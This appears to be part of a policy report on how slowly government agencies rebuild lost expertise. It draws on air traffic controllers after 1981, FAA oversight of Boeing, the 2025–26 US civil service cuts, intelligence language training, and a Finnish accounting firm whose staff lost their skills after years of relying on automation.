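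Reorganisations, changes of minister and uncompetitive pay accounted for much of that time, so it is weak evidence of how fast a civil service could recover if the government stuck to one plan. The best guide is probably the period from 2021 to early 2025, when the share of digital specialists rose from 3% to about 6%. At that rate, the share would take six or seven years to rise from 3% to 8%, the bottom of the industry range. This estimate is optimistic because half of the recruitment campaigns were failing by the end of the period, and hiring specialists does not by itself teach senior officials how to judge a bid.

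## How quickly do regulators and watchdogs recover after losing experienced staff?

Unlike Britain's digital team, many oversight bodies cannot hire people who already have the skills, because few other employers need anyone who can approve an aircraft design or judge whether a nuclear clean-up is safe. They have to train most recruits themselves, and it can take years before they let a recruit make decisions alone. When such a body loses staff, its headcount may therefore recover much sooner than the number of people who can work unsupervised.

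### Air traffic controllers after 1981

Some of the best figures are for air traffic controllers rather than inspectors. In August 1981 most controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, went on strike. Federal employees may not legally strike, and President Reagan fired those who did not return within two days. About 11,400 of 17,272 controllers walked out, according to NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the federal accident board that August and September. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) reports that more than 11,000 lost their jobs.

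With about a third of its controllers left, the air traffic control system could handle between 75% and 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Supervisors and military controllers filled in, and the FAA restricted flights at busy airports. The people filling in mostly knew the work already, so this is evidence of how much temporary measures can achieve, not of how quickly the FAA could replace the controllers it lost.

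Air traffic controllers can help us understand other kinds of expert judgement because the FAA certifies each controller individually. GAO's *Problems Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force* distinguishes developmental controllers, who direct some traffic while training, from full performance level controllers, whom the FAA has certified to work every position in a defined area. Instructors decide who is ready by watching them handle real aircraft. The number of certified controllers is therefore a rough count of the people whose judgement the FAA trusts, and few other organisations publish such a figure.

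Air traffic control recruits generally needed two to four years to reach full certification. Roughly four in ten failed the screening course at the FAA's academy, and others failed later, during training on the job. The FAA may well have needed nearly two recruits for every controller it certified.

GAO counted 16,200 controllers at the time of the strike, which differs from the accident board's figure, presumably because the two counted different jobs. The FAA thought this was more than it needed and set a goal of about 12,500 for 1984 and 1985. It had about that many in September 1985, but far fewer of them were fully certified than before the strike.

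The FAA made up the difference with overtime, which rose at the centres handling the main routes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* concluded in 1986 that the system was less safe than before the strike, despite the FAA's repeated assurances. This conclusion does not show how much of the problem was inexperience, because much of the evidence came from controllers who said they were overworked, and air traffic had also reached record levels. The official totals for the controller workforce were not much help either, because they included academy students and clerical workers, as GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986) pointed out.

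By 1991 the FAA was about 700 controllers short of a new goal of 18,300, so it employed slightly more than the accident board had counted before the strike. Some of the busiest facilities were still well below their standard. Broach (1998), in *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992*, also treats the recovery as lasting about a decade. It is harder to say when the number of fully certified controllers returned to its old level, but it clearly took more than four years and probably closer to ten.

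The government could have shortened the recovery by rehiring some of the controllers it had fired, but it barred them from returning. In a survey for GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), 60% of controllers and 85% of facility managers opposed rehiring any of them, partly because they feared it would hurt morale. President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993, and GAO dates the first rehiring to 1995. About 850 strikers had returned by 2006, according to the trade magazine Airways. The first to return had been away for fourteen years and must have had a lot to relearn.

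The FAA brought back retired staff for more than a decade in places with severe shortages, according to the encyclopedia entry *Air Traffic Controller Strike*. Many of the experienced controllers who had stayed then retired or became managers, which also left fewer people to train recruits.

Because the FAA had hired a whole workforce within a few years, much of it also reached retirement age together. The FAA's *2017-2026 Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* says that the long-expected wave of retirements peaked in 2007, twenty-six years after the strike.

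### The closing of Congress's technology office

The FAA began recruiting almost immediately, because aircraft were waiting. Congress did without its own technology advisers for more than twenty years.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific questions for its committees, such as whether lie detectors worked or a missile defence was feasible. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding it. At the time, the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said its reports took too long and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere.

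They were partly right. Members could still consult the National Academies, GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and the office's explicit knowledge survived in its old reports, which remained available. But Congress had lost a governing board with equal numbers from each party, and the permanent staff, who combined technical knowledge with experience of what committees needed, dispersed to other jobs.

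Universities and companies employed plenty of scientists, so a shortage of them can't explain the long gap. Congress could have reopened the office in any year by funding it, because the law that founded it was never repealed. Supporters tried several times and failed. GAO began doing occasional technology assessments in 2002, and in January 2019, with encouragement from Congress's spending committees, it created a science and technology team. The team started with about fifty people, many of them already at GAO, and roughly doubled within a few years.

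The political delay lasted over twenty-three years, and hiring took a small fraction of that time. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly the new team rebuilt what was lost, because the team started inside a large organisation with its own recruiters and lawyers, and some of its work is auditing science programmes. The team has no board drawn equally from both parties, so it did not replace everything Congress had lost.

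### Boeing and the FAA's engineers

An oversight body can also lose expertise gradually by letting the companies it oversees do more of the checking. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees at Boeing individually, but from 2009 Boeing ran a unit of them and chose its members.

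Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that the FAA had known too little about this software to judge Boeing's assessment of it independently. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

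More engineers might not have been enough. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the FAA, so even excellent engineers there could not have assessed it properly. Congressional investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own skilled specialists in Boeing's favour.

A December 2020 reform law addressed several of these weaknesses by requiring the FAA to approve the members of units like Boeing's, restricting what the agency could delegate on new safety-critical features, and authorising money for more technical staff. The FAA has since enlarged its Boeing oversight office, though not necessarily with people who can challenge a flight-control design.

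The next serious test of FAA oversight came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The accident board mainly blamed Boeing, but also listed ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. The failure was in manufacturing, so it reveals little about the agency's design engineers. Still, three years after the reform law, the FAA had not fully recovered its ability to check Boeing.

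### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The cuts to the American civil service since January 2025 make it possible to observe several agencies losing staff and trying to replace them at the same time. The president restricted hiring, told agencies to shrink, and offered employees paid leave until an agreed date if they resigned. GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* notes that the hiring restrictions allowed exemptions for national security, among other reasons. The civil service had a net loss of nearly 265,000 people, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*.

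The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions, a tenth of the total, and GAO found that it had no plan to review the effects. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts, according to Noury (2026) in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The administration argued that the government had become too large and that smaller agencies would respond faster. Some of this is plausible, since agencies do accumulate jobs that nobody would create today, but without a review it would be hard to tell those jobs from essential ones.

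| Agency or office | Staff before | Staff after | Hiring and rehiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security agency (NNSA) | 1,991 | 1,755 | All but 28 of several hundred dismissals reversed; 35 people hired in a year |
| Cybersecurity agency (CISA) | about 3,300 | 2,389 | More than 200 added, more than 400 expected |
| Institute of Education Sciences | 192 | 22 | 7 laid-off staff rehired; at least 9 statisticians and analysts hired |
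| Energy Department office at Hanford | 305 | 209 | Goal of 22 hires in a year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,957 | 2,477 | About 270 people hired |

(The periods differ slightly, and the hiring figures overlap with the staff totals in some rows.)

The NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, reversed its dismissals fastest. It fired up to 350 people on 13 February 2025, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers* (2025). By late the next night, its acting director had withdrawn all but 28 of the dismissals, but the agency could not reach everyone and some were unsure about coming back. The Energy Department said instead that it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative jobs. In Exchange Monitor's *Lawmakers overseeing DOE labs cite security concerns with mass firings*, Senator Mike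 Lee defended the dismissals on the same grounds and added that they were few compared with the number hired under President Biden.

Whichever count is right, the reversal did not prevent a larger loss. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that the agency shrank by 236 people, or 11.9%, mainly because people retired or resigned and it hired very few replacements. *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a summary of the same audit on the blog Bureaucracy Times, adds that 256 people left in four quarters and that staff in the most essential occupations fell from 983 to 849. The agency could have used its national security exemption to hire more.

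Officials told GAO that the agency had responded by scaling back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials, and one field office lost about 40% of the staff who did that work. The agency hopes AI will make up some of the difference, and its technology chief expects to need fewer people as a result. But Bureaucracy Times notes that officials said staff expertise and the rules on classified work limit how much AI they can use.

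The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends federal networks and helps companies protect infrastructure such as power grids. It lost about 1,000 people, including members of the "red teams" that attack systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* (2026) reports that the White House wanted the agency to focus on its core mission and drop duplicate programmes, and accused it of helping to censor Americans.

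About a year after the cuts began, CISA was planning to grow again. Its March 2026 plan was for about 300 hires (Bhakta, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, 2026). In June its acting director expected to make 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, then raised the target to roughly 600 hires and said this would take twelve months or longer. However, the administration's budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more of the agency's jobs (MeriTalk, *Mullin*, 2026).

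In September, about 250 prospective CISA hires were still waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The White House later announced that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected more than 400 others within months (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). If they all arrive, CISA will have replaced well over half of the people it lost within about two years of losing them. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much of the lost knowledge it has replaced. Five members of Congress asked GAO to find out, saying little was known about it (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

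The statistical agencies had less obvious emergencies. The best figures are for the national centre for education statistics, which went from 104 people to 12 in a year. The centre is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026) reports that the department had listed 166 of the institute's staff as doing legally required work. The department later rehired seven people after paying them a combined $300,000 in severance, and told GAO that it lacked specialists in advanced statistical methods.

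The institute published its main annual report for 2025 eleven months late and in a shorter form, but this output recovered quickly, and the 2026 edition came out on time. However, seven of at least nine new statisticians and analysts were assigned to a single programme, the national school test, and other work remained understaffed. The department described its new hiring as disciplined management and said that GAO had ignored its successes. It could also cite savings in pay and benefits, which GAO estimated at $33 million, against $19 million spent on the departures, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*.

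Staffing cuts also badly hurt the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the unemployment figures. Experts expected the lost expertise to take some time to replace, according to *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026).

The best evidence on competence comes from the Energy Department office that pays contractors to clean up nuclear sites and checks their work. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the office's vacancy rate had reached 45% by the end of fiscal 2025, up from 17% in GAO's 2024 report. NOTUS reported that all four facility oversight jobs were vacant at Carlsbad, the country's only deep repository for certain kinds of nuclear waste. The department insisted that it still had the expertise it needed.

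At Hanford, the former plutonium site in Washington state, a federal employee with two to five years on the job can still count as a "new hire" because there is so much to learn. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, reports that some project directors need up to ten years to qualify fully. (The staff totals in the article imply a loss of 31%, not 37%.) Vacancies had not yet stopped any work, partly because the Department of Energy had passed some tasks to the contractors it oversees. The FAA did the same with Boeing on a larger scale, and Hanford's delegation may be just as hard to reverse.

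The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is the main counterexample. It lost a sixth of its staff, yet most of the officials and outsiders GAO consulted were not worried about safety or timely reviews. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a blog post that defends the changes, adds that the commission had recently approved construction of a new kind of reactor four months early. The post also notes that the commission grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license the two Vogtle reactors.

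An oversight body can therefore lose staff without slowing down, particularly if it also simplifies its procedures. But fast approvals don't show whether its decisions are as good as before. GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether the new procedures had made up for the lost staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power* also notes that the commission expects many more applications, which will be a harder test of those procedures.

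### Why headcount recovers before competence

Recovery involves three delays, which official figures often combine. First somebody has to decide to rebuild, then the organisation has to fill the posts, and then the new staff have to become good enough to work alone.

| Case | Deciding to rebuild | Filling posts | Restoring judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers | Almost immediate | About 4 years to reach a reduced goal, about 10 to pass the old total | More than 4 years, probably closer to 10 |
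| Congress's technology advisers | Over 23 years | A few years | Hard to compare, because the new team's work differs |
| Aircraft certification | 21 months from the second crash to the reform law | Under way since 2021 | Still in doubt in 2024 |
| CISA | About a year | Over 200 hires at least six months after the first plan | Not yet known |
| Hanford project directors | Within months, on a small scale | 22 hires planned for the whole office in the first year | Up to 10 years |

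Money shortens some of these delays more than others. An agency can fill posts faster by paying more or by speeding up background checks. It can do much less to shorten the time a recruit needs to see enough difficult cases, some of which may come up only once a year.

Hiring can at first reduce how much work an office gets done. Suppose a tax inspectorate has 100 experienced auditors, 40 of them leave, and it hires 40 recruits within a year. Each recruit needs three years of training and takes up a quarter of an experienced auditor's time. Teaching therefore uses the equivalent of ten of the 60 remaining auditors, which leaves 50 to do audits. The recruits will do some useful work under supervision, but the inspectorate may have less capacity for hard cases with every post filled than it had before it hired them. If a quarter of the recruits then fail to qualify, it will have only 90 competent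 auditors after the three years, even if nobody else leaves.

Some experienced staff leave before they finish training their replacements. At Hanford, 62 of the 209 remaining federal employees will be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2030. A project director who starts training now could need until 2036 to qualify, so many of the people best able to teach her may have left before she is halfway through.

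## Why does language and regional expertise take so long to restore in intelligence agencies?

An intelligence analyst who covers the Arab world needs years of training, including nearly two years learning Arabic, before anyone should rely on her judgement. Intelligence agencies publish few figures about their staff, so the best evidence comes from the FBI, which hires linguists to listen to wiretaps, and from armies and foreign ministries, which need similar skills.

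### From applicant to analyst

American agencies grade language skills from 0 to 5. A level-2 speaker can handle routine work and concrete topics, while a level-3 speaker can take part in most professional discussions. GAO's *Foreign Languages* (2002) cites government research that found level-3 speakers were up to four times as productive as level-2 speakers.

An agency first has to hire people and clear them to see classified information. Before late 2001, the FBI took about two years to hire a contract linguist, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). The FBI cut this to 13 months by early 2004, but a year later the auditors put the average at 16 months. A consulting firm found that, excluding the final clearance decision, applications sat idle for over 70% of the processing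 time. By 2009 the average was 19 months, according to Transpanish's *FBI's lack of translators*.

Those applicants already spoke the language, but most future analysts have to learn it. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, usually needs 44 weeks of full-time teaching to bring an English speaker to level 3 in Russian, Dari, Farsi or Urdu, and 88 weeks in Arabic. GAO's *Department of State* (2017) notes that students of Arabic generally spend the second 44 weeks at a school overseas. The armed forces' Defense Language Institute in California runs courses of 26 to 64 weeks, according to DLNSEO's *DOD Language Training*. Its School of Resident Education offers experienced linguists further courses of 47 weeks in Arabic and 36 weeks in Russian or Persian.

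| Step | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and clearance | 16 months | 16 months |
| Full-time study to level 3 | 10 months | 20 months |
| First posting in the region | 24 months | 24 months |
| Analysis under supervision | 24 months | 24 months |
| Total | about 6 years | 7 years |

The last two steps are assumptions. If the recruit does her supervised analysis at an embassy, those steps overlap, and the totals fall to about four and five years. But the table also assumes that she passes every exam and never waits for a course to start. For comparison, GAO's *State Department* (2003) reports that department officials said it would take up to ten years to hire and promote enough junior officers to greatly reduce a shortage at the middle level.

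Ian Proud, a former British diplomat, reports that 64% of British diplomats who take Arabic training do not reach the required standard, although the training can last almost two years and cost £240,000 per person. The figure for Russian is 40% (Proud (2025), in *The procession of university language closures will trip up UK diplomacy*). At the Arabic failure rate, the Foreign Office would have to train about 28 people to get ten qualified speakers, unless some passed later.

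A recruit who has learned a language must also learn to judge the country's politics. Suppose the Kremlin moves a regional governor to a job in Moscow. After 44 weeks of Russian, a recruit can read the announcement, but she may not be able to tell whether the governor has been promoted or pushed aside. That depends on what happened to the last few people in the job and on who his friends are. She learns to judge this by working alongside someone who has followed Russian politics for years, and by seeing some of her own predictions fail. An agency can speed up language training by adding hours, but not this kind of learning, because she has to wait for events to test her predictions.

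### Arabic and Pashto after September 2001

On 11 September 2001 the FBI had 70 Arabic linguists and one who knew Pashto, which is widely spoken in Afghanistan. In March 2002 GAO told Congress that a decade of staff cuts and limited hiring had left some agencies with an ageing core of linguists. The Army had filled only half of its jobs for Arabic translators and interpreters, and 13 of its 40 jobs for Persian. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted that the 9/11 Commission blamed a shortage of translators at the FBI for a significant backlog of untranslated intercepts.

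Six days after the September 11 attacks, the FBI's director appealed for linguists, and more than 20,000 people applied within a month. The bureau's language budget had more than tripled by 2004. The Defense Language Institute set up an emergency unit that later became its Multi-language School (Defense Language Institute, *Language Schools*). The State Department's recruitment programme, the Diplomatic Readiness Initiative, aimed partly to hire extra staff so that others could be away training (GAO, *State Department*).

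By April 2004 the FBI had 216 Arabic linguists and eight for Pashto, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004). But between 2001 and 2003 the audio it collected in the main counterterrorism languages grew by 45%, and the pages of text increased almost sevenfold. The Inspector General calculated that linguists had not reviewed about 500,000 hours of audio collected since the September 11 attacks, or 30% of the total. The FBI's data were imprecise, and some of the recordings may have contained nothing important, or no foreign language at all.

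Five years later the backlog was larger but less alarming. According to Privacy SOS, the 2009 audit found that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours it had collected, but only 47,000 of those hours concerned terrorism. Nearly all the rest was counterintelligence material, such as recordings of suspected spies. The Department of Justice (2010) replied that even the 47,000 figure included duplicates, and that the terrorism backlog was just over 0.5 percent of what the FBI had collected. In 2004 the FBI's language section still aimed to cover everything the bureau collected, but by 2010 the department said the FBI lacked the resources to review all the counterintelligence audio and gave priority to the recordings most likely to be useful.

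The FBI had mostly solved its most urgent problem within eight years. It did so partly by choosing what to ignore, because its number of linguists had fallen from a peak of about 1,340 in 2005 to 1,298 by September 2008, according to *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says*, a press report reposted on Linguist List. The bureau was also still missing its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages.

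Diplomats recovered more slowly. In 2006 GAO found that almost a third of the staff in jobs requiring a language did not meet the requirement, including 60% in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen. Later audits, including one in 2009 by GAO, used the same kind of measure:

| Share of officers below the language requirement | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All overseas jobs requiring a language | 31% | 23% |
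| Near East | about 40% | 37% |
| South and Central Asia | about 40% | 31% |

Fifteen years after the attacks, more than a third of these officers in the Near East still did not meet the language requirements of their jobs. The percentages understate the progress, because the State Department increased the number of jobs that required a language from 2,581 in 2001 to 4,461 in 2016, though it may not have counted them the same way in both years. It must therefore have had many more qualified people by 2016.

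### Russia after the Cold War

American expertise on Russia seems to have declined unevenly after 1991. In 2001 the Army lacked 37% of the Russian translators and interpreters it needed, but only 4% of the Russian speakers it needed to collect intelligence from people. The FBI had 88 Russian linguists, more than it had for Arabic, and added 15 more by 2004. The trend after that is hard to follow, partly because the bureau normally keeps the number of linguists it has in each language secret.

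The British decline is better documented, because Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 prompted several parliamentary inquiries. Tony Brenton, a former ambassador to Moscow, told one of them that people in Whitehall had complained that the Foreign Office could not give the advice they needed (reported in The Independent). In March 2015 the chair of the defence committee, Rory Stewart, told MPs that Britain lacked intelligence on Russia "at every level" (Aston (2015), in *UK lacks capacity to effectively tackle Russian threat*). The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in *Russia* (2016) that British expertise had "withered on the vine" (quoted in Shephard Media's *Farnborough 2016* (2016)). The Foreign Affairs Committee thought it had "disintegrated" (Civil Service World's *FCO's Russian expertise has "disintegrated", MPs warn* (2017)).

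The Foreign Office (2017) said, in reply to a request for information, that 163 of its employees had some Russian, from basic to degree level. But the committee had heard that only six people in the Foreign Office covered the former Soviet Union apart from the Baltic states (presumably not counting the embassy in Moscow), and that the defence ministry had one person left to analyse Russia's military capabilities (IBTimes UK). Britain seems to have had many more people who could speak some Russian than people whose job was to understand Russia.

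(Better expertise might not have helped much in 2014. An experienced analyst can explain a government's motives and still fail to predict an invasion that its leader tells almost nobody about.)

Since then the number of Russian speakers has recovered somewhat. Britain's defence ministry had 81 Russian specialists in September 2018 and 163 in January 2024, according to Army Technology (2024). The ministry counts anyone who has a current test result at level 2 or above, or who teaches the language, so many of them may not be good enough for analysis. Over the same period its Arabic specialists fell from 196 to 99, and it had only five for Dari and Pashto, after more than a decade of war in Afghanistan.

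Foreign Office staff held almost 100 valid Russian qualifications at or above the standard for diplomatic work in November 2025, according to Malhotra, the minister responsible (*Russia*, 2025). She noted that the figure excludes native speakers and people with other qualifications. Proud, however, claims that a third of British diplomats in Moscow cannot speak Russian (*Britain's diplomats need language classes*).

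### The Foreign Office language school

The Foreign Office opened a language centre in 1978 and closed it in 2007, after which private firms around London did the teaching (Civil Service World, *FCO launches new language academy*, 2013). According to the Association for Language Learning, the closure saved about £1 million a year, and in 2011 William Hague, then foreign secretary, promised to reopen a centre and spend up to £1 million more a year on language teaching, a 30% increase.

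The new school opened on 19 September 2013, two years after the announcement, with 40 classrooms and space for up to 1,000 students a year. In a speech that day, *Foreign Secretary opens Foreign Office language school*, Hague (2013) called the closure "an act of supreme short-sightedness". He also wanted diplomats on long courses to stay in touch with their colleagues, which was hard when they studied all over London. Within 14 months, 813 people had studied 45 languages there, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2014).

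The school took two years to produce its first lessons, and it is much less clear whether the school has restored what the Foreign Office had before. A contractor runs it, and Proud blames the poor exam results partly on replacing a fully staffed school with a general supplier whose freelance teachers increasingly prefer to work online. He gives no pass rates from before 2007, so the old school might not have done much better. In June 2026 the Foreign Office gave notice that it would look for a supplier to run the centre and teach up to 87 languages (FCDO's *Provision of UK Based Language Training* (2026)).

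### Quicker ways to fill the gap

Agencies can skip the language course by hiring people who grew up speaking the language. The FBI restored much of its ability to translate this way after 2001. These recruits may also catch a joke or a regional expression that a graduate of an 88-week course would miss. But they don't necessarily know how a terrorist group or a foreign ministry works, and they may translate poorly despite being fluent.

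In fiscal 2004 the FBI selected 2,930 applicants for processing and hired 226 contract linguists. About 1,300 failed the language test, and about 140 failed the polygraph or another security check. Clearance rules therefore seem to have delayed hiring more than they reduced the number of eligible applicants, though some people probably gave up waiting. Native speakers often have relatives abroad, and investigators need longer to check whether a foreign government could use those relatives to pressure the applicant. The slow checks are justified because one disloyal linguist could reveal which telephones the FBI was tapping.

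When the FBI badly needed speakers of a particular language, it cut the average to 31 days without skipping any checks, by stopping other work and flying applicants in for tests. It could not keep this up for long, but the example suggests that an agency could shorten the first step of the timeline considerably if it paid for enough testers and investigators.

Between September 2001 and March 2005, the FBI added 439 contract linguists but only 16 staff linguists. Contractors could do the same translation, but those on terrorism and counterintelligence cases worked about 29 hours a week and did not have to be available. FBI officials said this could disrupt investigations when agents needed someone to listen to a call almost as it happened. The Army used more than 1,000 contract linguists in Bosnia and Kosovo, which met the need there but left the Army with few of those skills afterwards.

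Reservists can fill some jobs that need language or regional expertise, and they may already have a security clearance. They are most useful for deployments of a few months, because they have other employers. Their language skills also fade without use, and the British Foreign Office treats passes in its own language exams as valid for only five years.

Unlike native speakers with no training in politics, academics can quickly restore some of a government's judgement about a country. British MPs relied on academics for some of their evidence about Russia. A professor who has studied Iranian politics for twenty years can give a good opinion on her first day, but she can't read the intercepts without a clearance, and she may not want one if it would restrict what she can publish.

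### Can machine translation replace linguists?

By 2010 the FBI was using automated tools to choose which electronic files people should read. It had left 14.2 million of 46 million files unreviewed, and the Department of Justice argued that reading every one would waste money. AI systems can now draft a usable translation of most ordinary documents in seconds, so a similar backlog of text would probably be a much smaller problem today.

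Intercepted conversations are harder to interpret because people who suspect that somebody is listening speak cryptically, and FBI linguists have to recognise coded words and hints. If a caller says that the wedding is on Thursday, a program can translate the sentence perfectly, but somebody still has to know that nobody in the family is engaged to realise that "wedding" may be code. An AI system with access to the rest of the case might notice that too. Agencies publish very little about how well such systems do on real intercepts, so any estimate of how many linguists the systems could replace is mostly a guess.

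Mistakes are also hard to find when a system decides what people review. If it ranks an important recording too low, nobody listens to it, and the agency may never learn what it missed. Linguists could check a random sample of the low-ranked recordings, but the agency would need to keep linguists for every language it cares about. If it lets them go and then discovers that the system handles Yemeni dialects badly, it might need 16 months to hire replacements who already speak Arabic, and several years to train people who don't.

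### Why governments let the expertise lapse again

Governments find it hard to predict which languages they will need. Few people in August 2001 would have argued for a large Pashto department. A minister who cut one would have saved money immediately and would probably have left office before anyone regretted it. A crisis can begin within days, but a new Arabic course takes 88 weeks to produce its first graduates, so governments that train only for the current crisis will usually lack the speakers they need when the next one begins.

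Specializing doesn't always help an officer's career. GAO found in 2006 that State Department staff thought spending too long in one region might hurt their chances of promotion, which could discourage them from taking jobs that would maintain their language skills. An officer who moves to Brazil after four years in Cairo may gain broader experience, but her Arabic will be rusty by the time she is senior enough to advise on Egypt.

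Universities used to supply some of the training. Proud wrote in November 2025 that Nottingham had suspended applications for its foreign language degrees, and that applications to study Mandarin in Britain had fallen by 21% since 2012. He partly blames the government, which he says gives students little sign that it wants linguists. If fewer students learn Russian or Mandarin, the Foreign Office has to teach more recruits from the beginning, at a cost of up to £167,000 each for Russian.

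The American cuts of 2025 and 2026 also reached regional experts. The New Republic's *Trump's Civil Service Cuts Are Now Putting Americans in Danger* (2026) reports that the State Department made deep cuts to its Near East bureau. Days before the United States went to war with Iran, the FBI's director fired dozens of people from a counterintelligence unit that watched the country, because they had worked on an investigation of Donald Trump. The administration had sidelined much of Voice of America, which broadcasts to Iran in Persian, although a judge ordered it to bring back more than a thousand employees. The article openly criticizes the administration, but also quotes a former official, Jeff Greene, who warned against assuming the government had no experts left.

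The British Foreign Office also expects to lose between 15% and 25% of its staff by 2029, according to a summary of parliamentary evidence by Beyond the Vote (2025). The department offered a voluntary exit scheme for 500 people in 2025–26, and managers were to vet applications so that it kept critical skills. They may struggle to protect language skills, because the department has no full central record of which languages its staff speak and told Parliament that compiling one would cost too much (Malhotra (2025), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*).

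## What happens when people must work without automation they relied on?

Organisations seldom remove automation that works, so researchers have rarely been able to observe people going back to working without it. The case closest to the work of an oversight body is a Finnish accounting firm that stopped using a reliable program and found that its accountants could no longer do the work themselves. Researchers learned of it by chance, when an accountant mentioned it in an interview about automation. One of them, Esko Penttinen, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, that such cases are extremely difficult to study because organisations don't like to discuss their failures.

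### The accounting firm

The firm keeps the books of other companies, some of which own many fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Each year an accountant writes off part of an asset's cost as depreciation. In Finland the amount in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. If a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 for tax, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and keep adjusting it in later years. If nobody does, the differences accumulate across hundreds of assets, and after a few years they are very hard to trace.

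The program did nearly all of this. An accountant typed in an asset's price and chose a depreciation method. The program then calculated the figures and produced a report that matched the tax office's own form. It also drafted answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on the case, draws on 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. Most worked at the firm, and two worked for the company that sold the program. Only three had used both the program and its replacement. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds interviews up to September 2020, for a total of 25. The firm used the program for more than a decade according to the first paper, but the second dates its introduction to 2008, which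 makes it seven years.

In 2015 senior managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted everybody to use the same one. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. They had asked for such functions but could not say which ones they needed, because they did not know everything the old program did. The firm left out one function as a "luxury feature", then found that it was the one that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns.

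Nobody did the allocation by hand, because nobody realised it needed doing. Some months later, the tax office and several clients began asking why balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The accountants had also lost more basic knowledge, and several times did not know how to calculate or report an asset's depreciation. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

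One of the three people who had used both systems had not done this work before the program arrived. The program had kept her from ever learning the skill, so she had no earlier experience to help her learn it faster.

### Why nobody noticed

The program rarely made mistakes, and Penttinen told Athow that it was, in a way, "too perfect". Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports, and the company that sold it updated it whenever the law changed.

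The firm had taken some precautions. The program could show how it had reached each figure, and the firm appointed one accountant to follow changes in the rules and teach the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled often not paying attention during the internal training because the program would handle any change in the law. The firm required only the appointed expert to take outside courses, and it never assessed what the others knew.

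In 2023 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained what had happened as a loop. People can make a slow, difficult task easier by practising for years, or immediately by handing it to a program. If the program works well, they stop worrying about the task. They pay less attention to how the program does the calculation, make less effort to keep up with the rules, and check the results less carefully. Their skill fades, which makes the task even harder to do by hand and gives them more reason to rely on the program.

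A second loop involves the managers. They see that the program saves time and see no sign of trouble, so they don't insist on training, and the accountants' checking gets even weaker.

The program's explanations seem to have given the accountants a way to keep understanding the work but less reason to do so, because they trusted that an explanation would be there if they ever needed one. An oversight body that chose an AI system for its clear explanations could make the same mistake.

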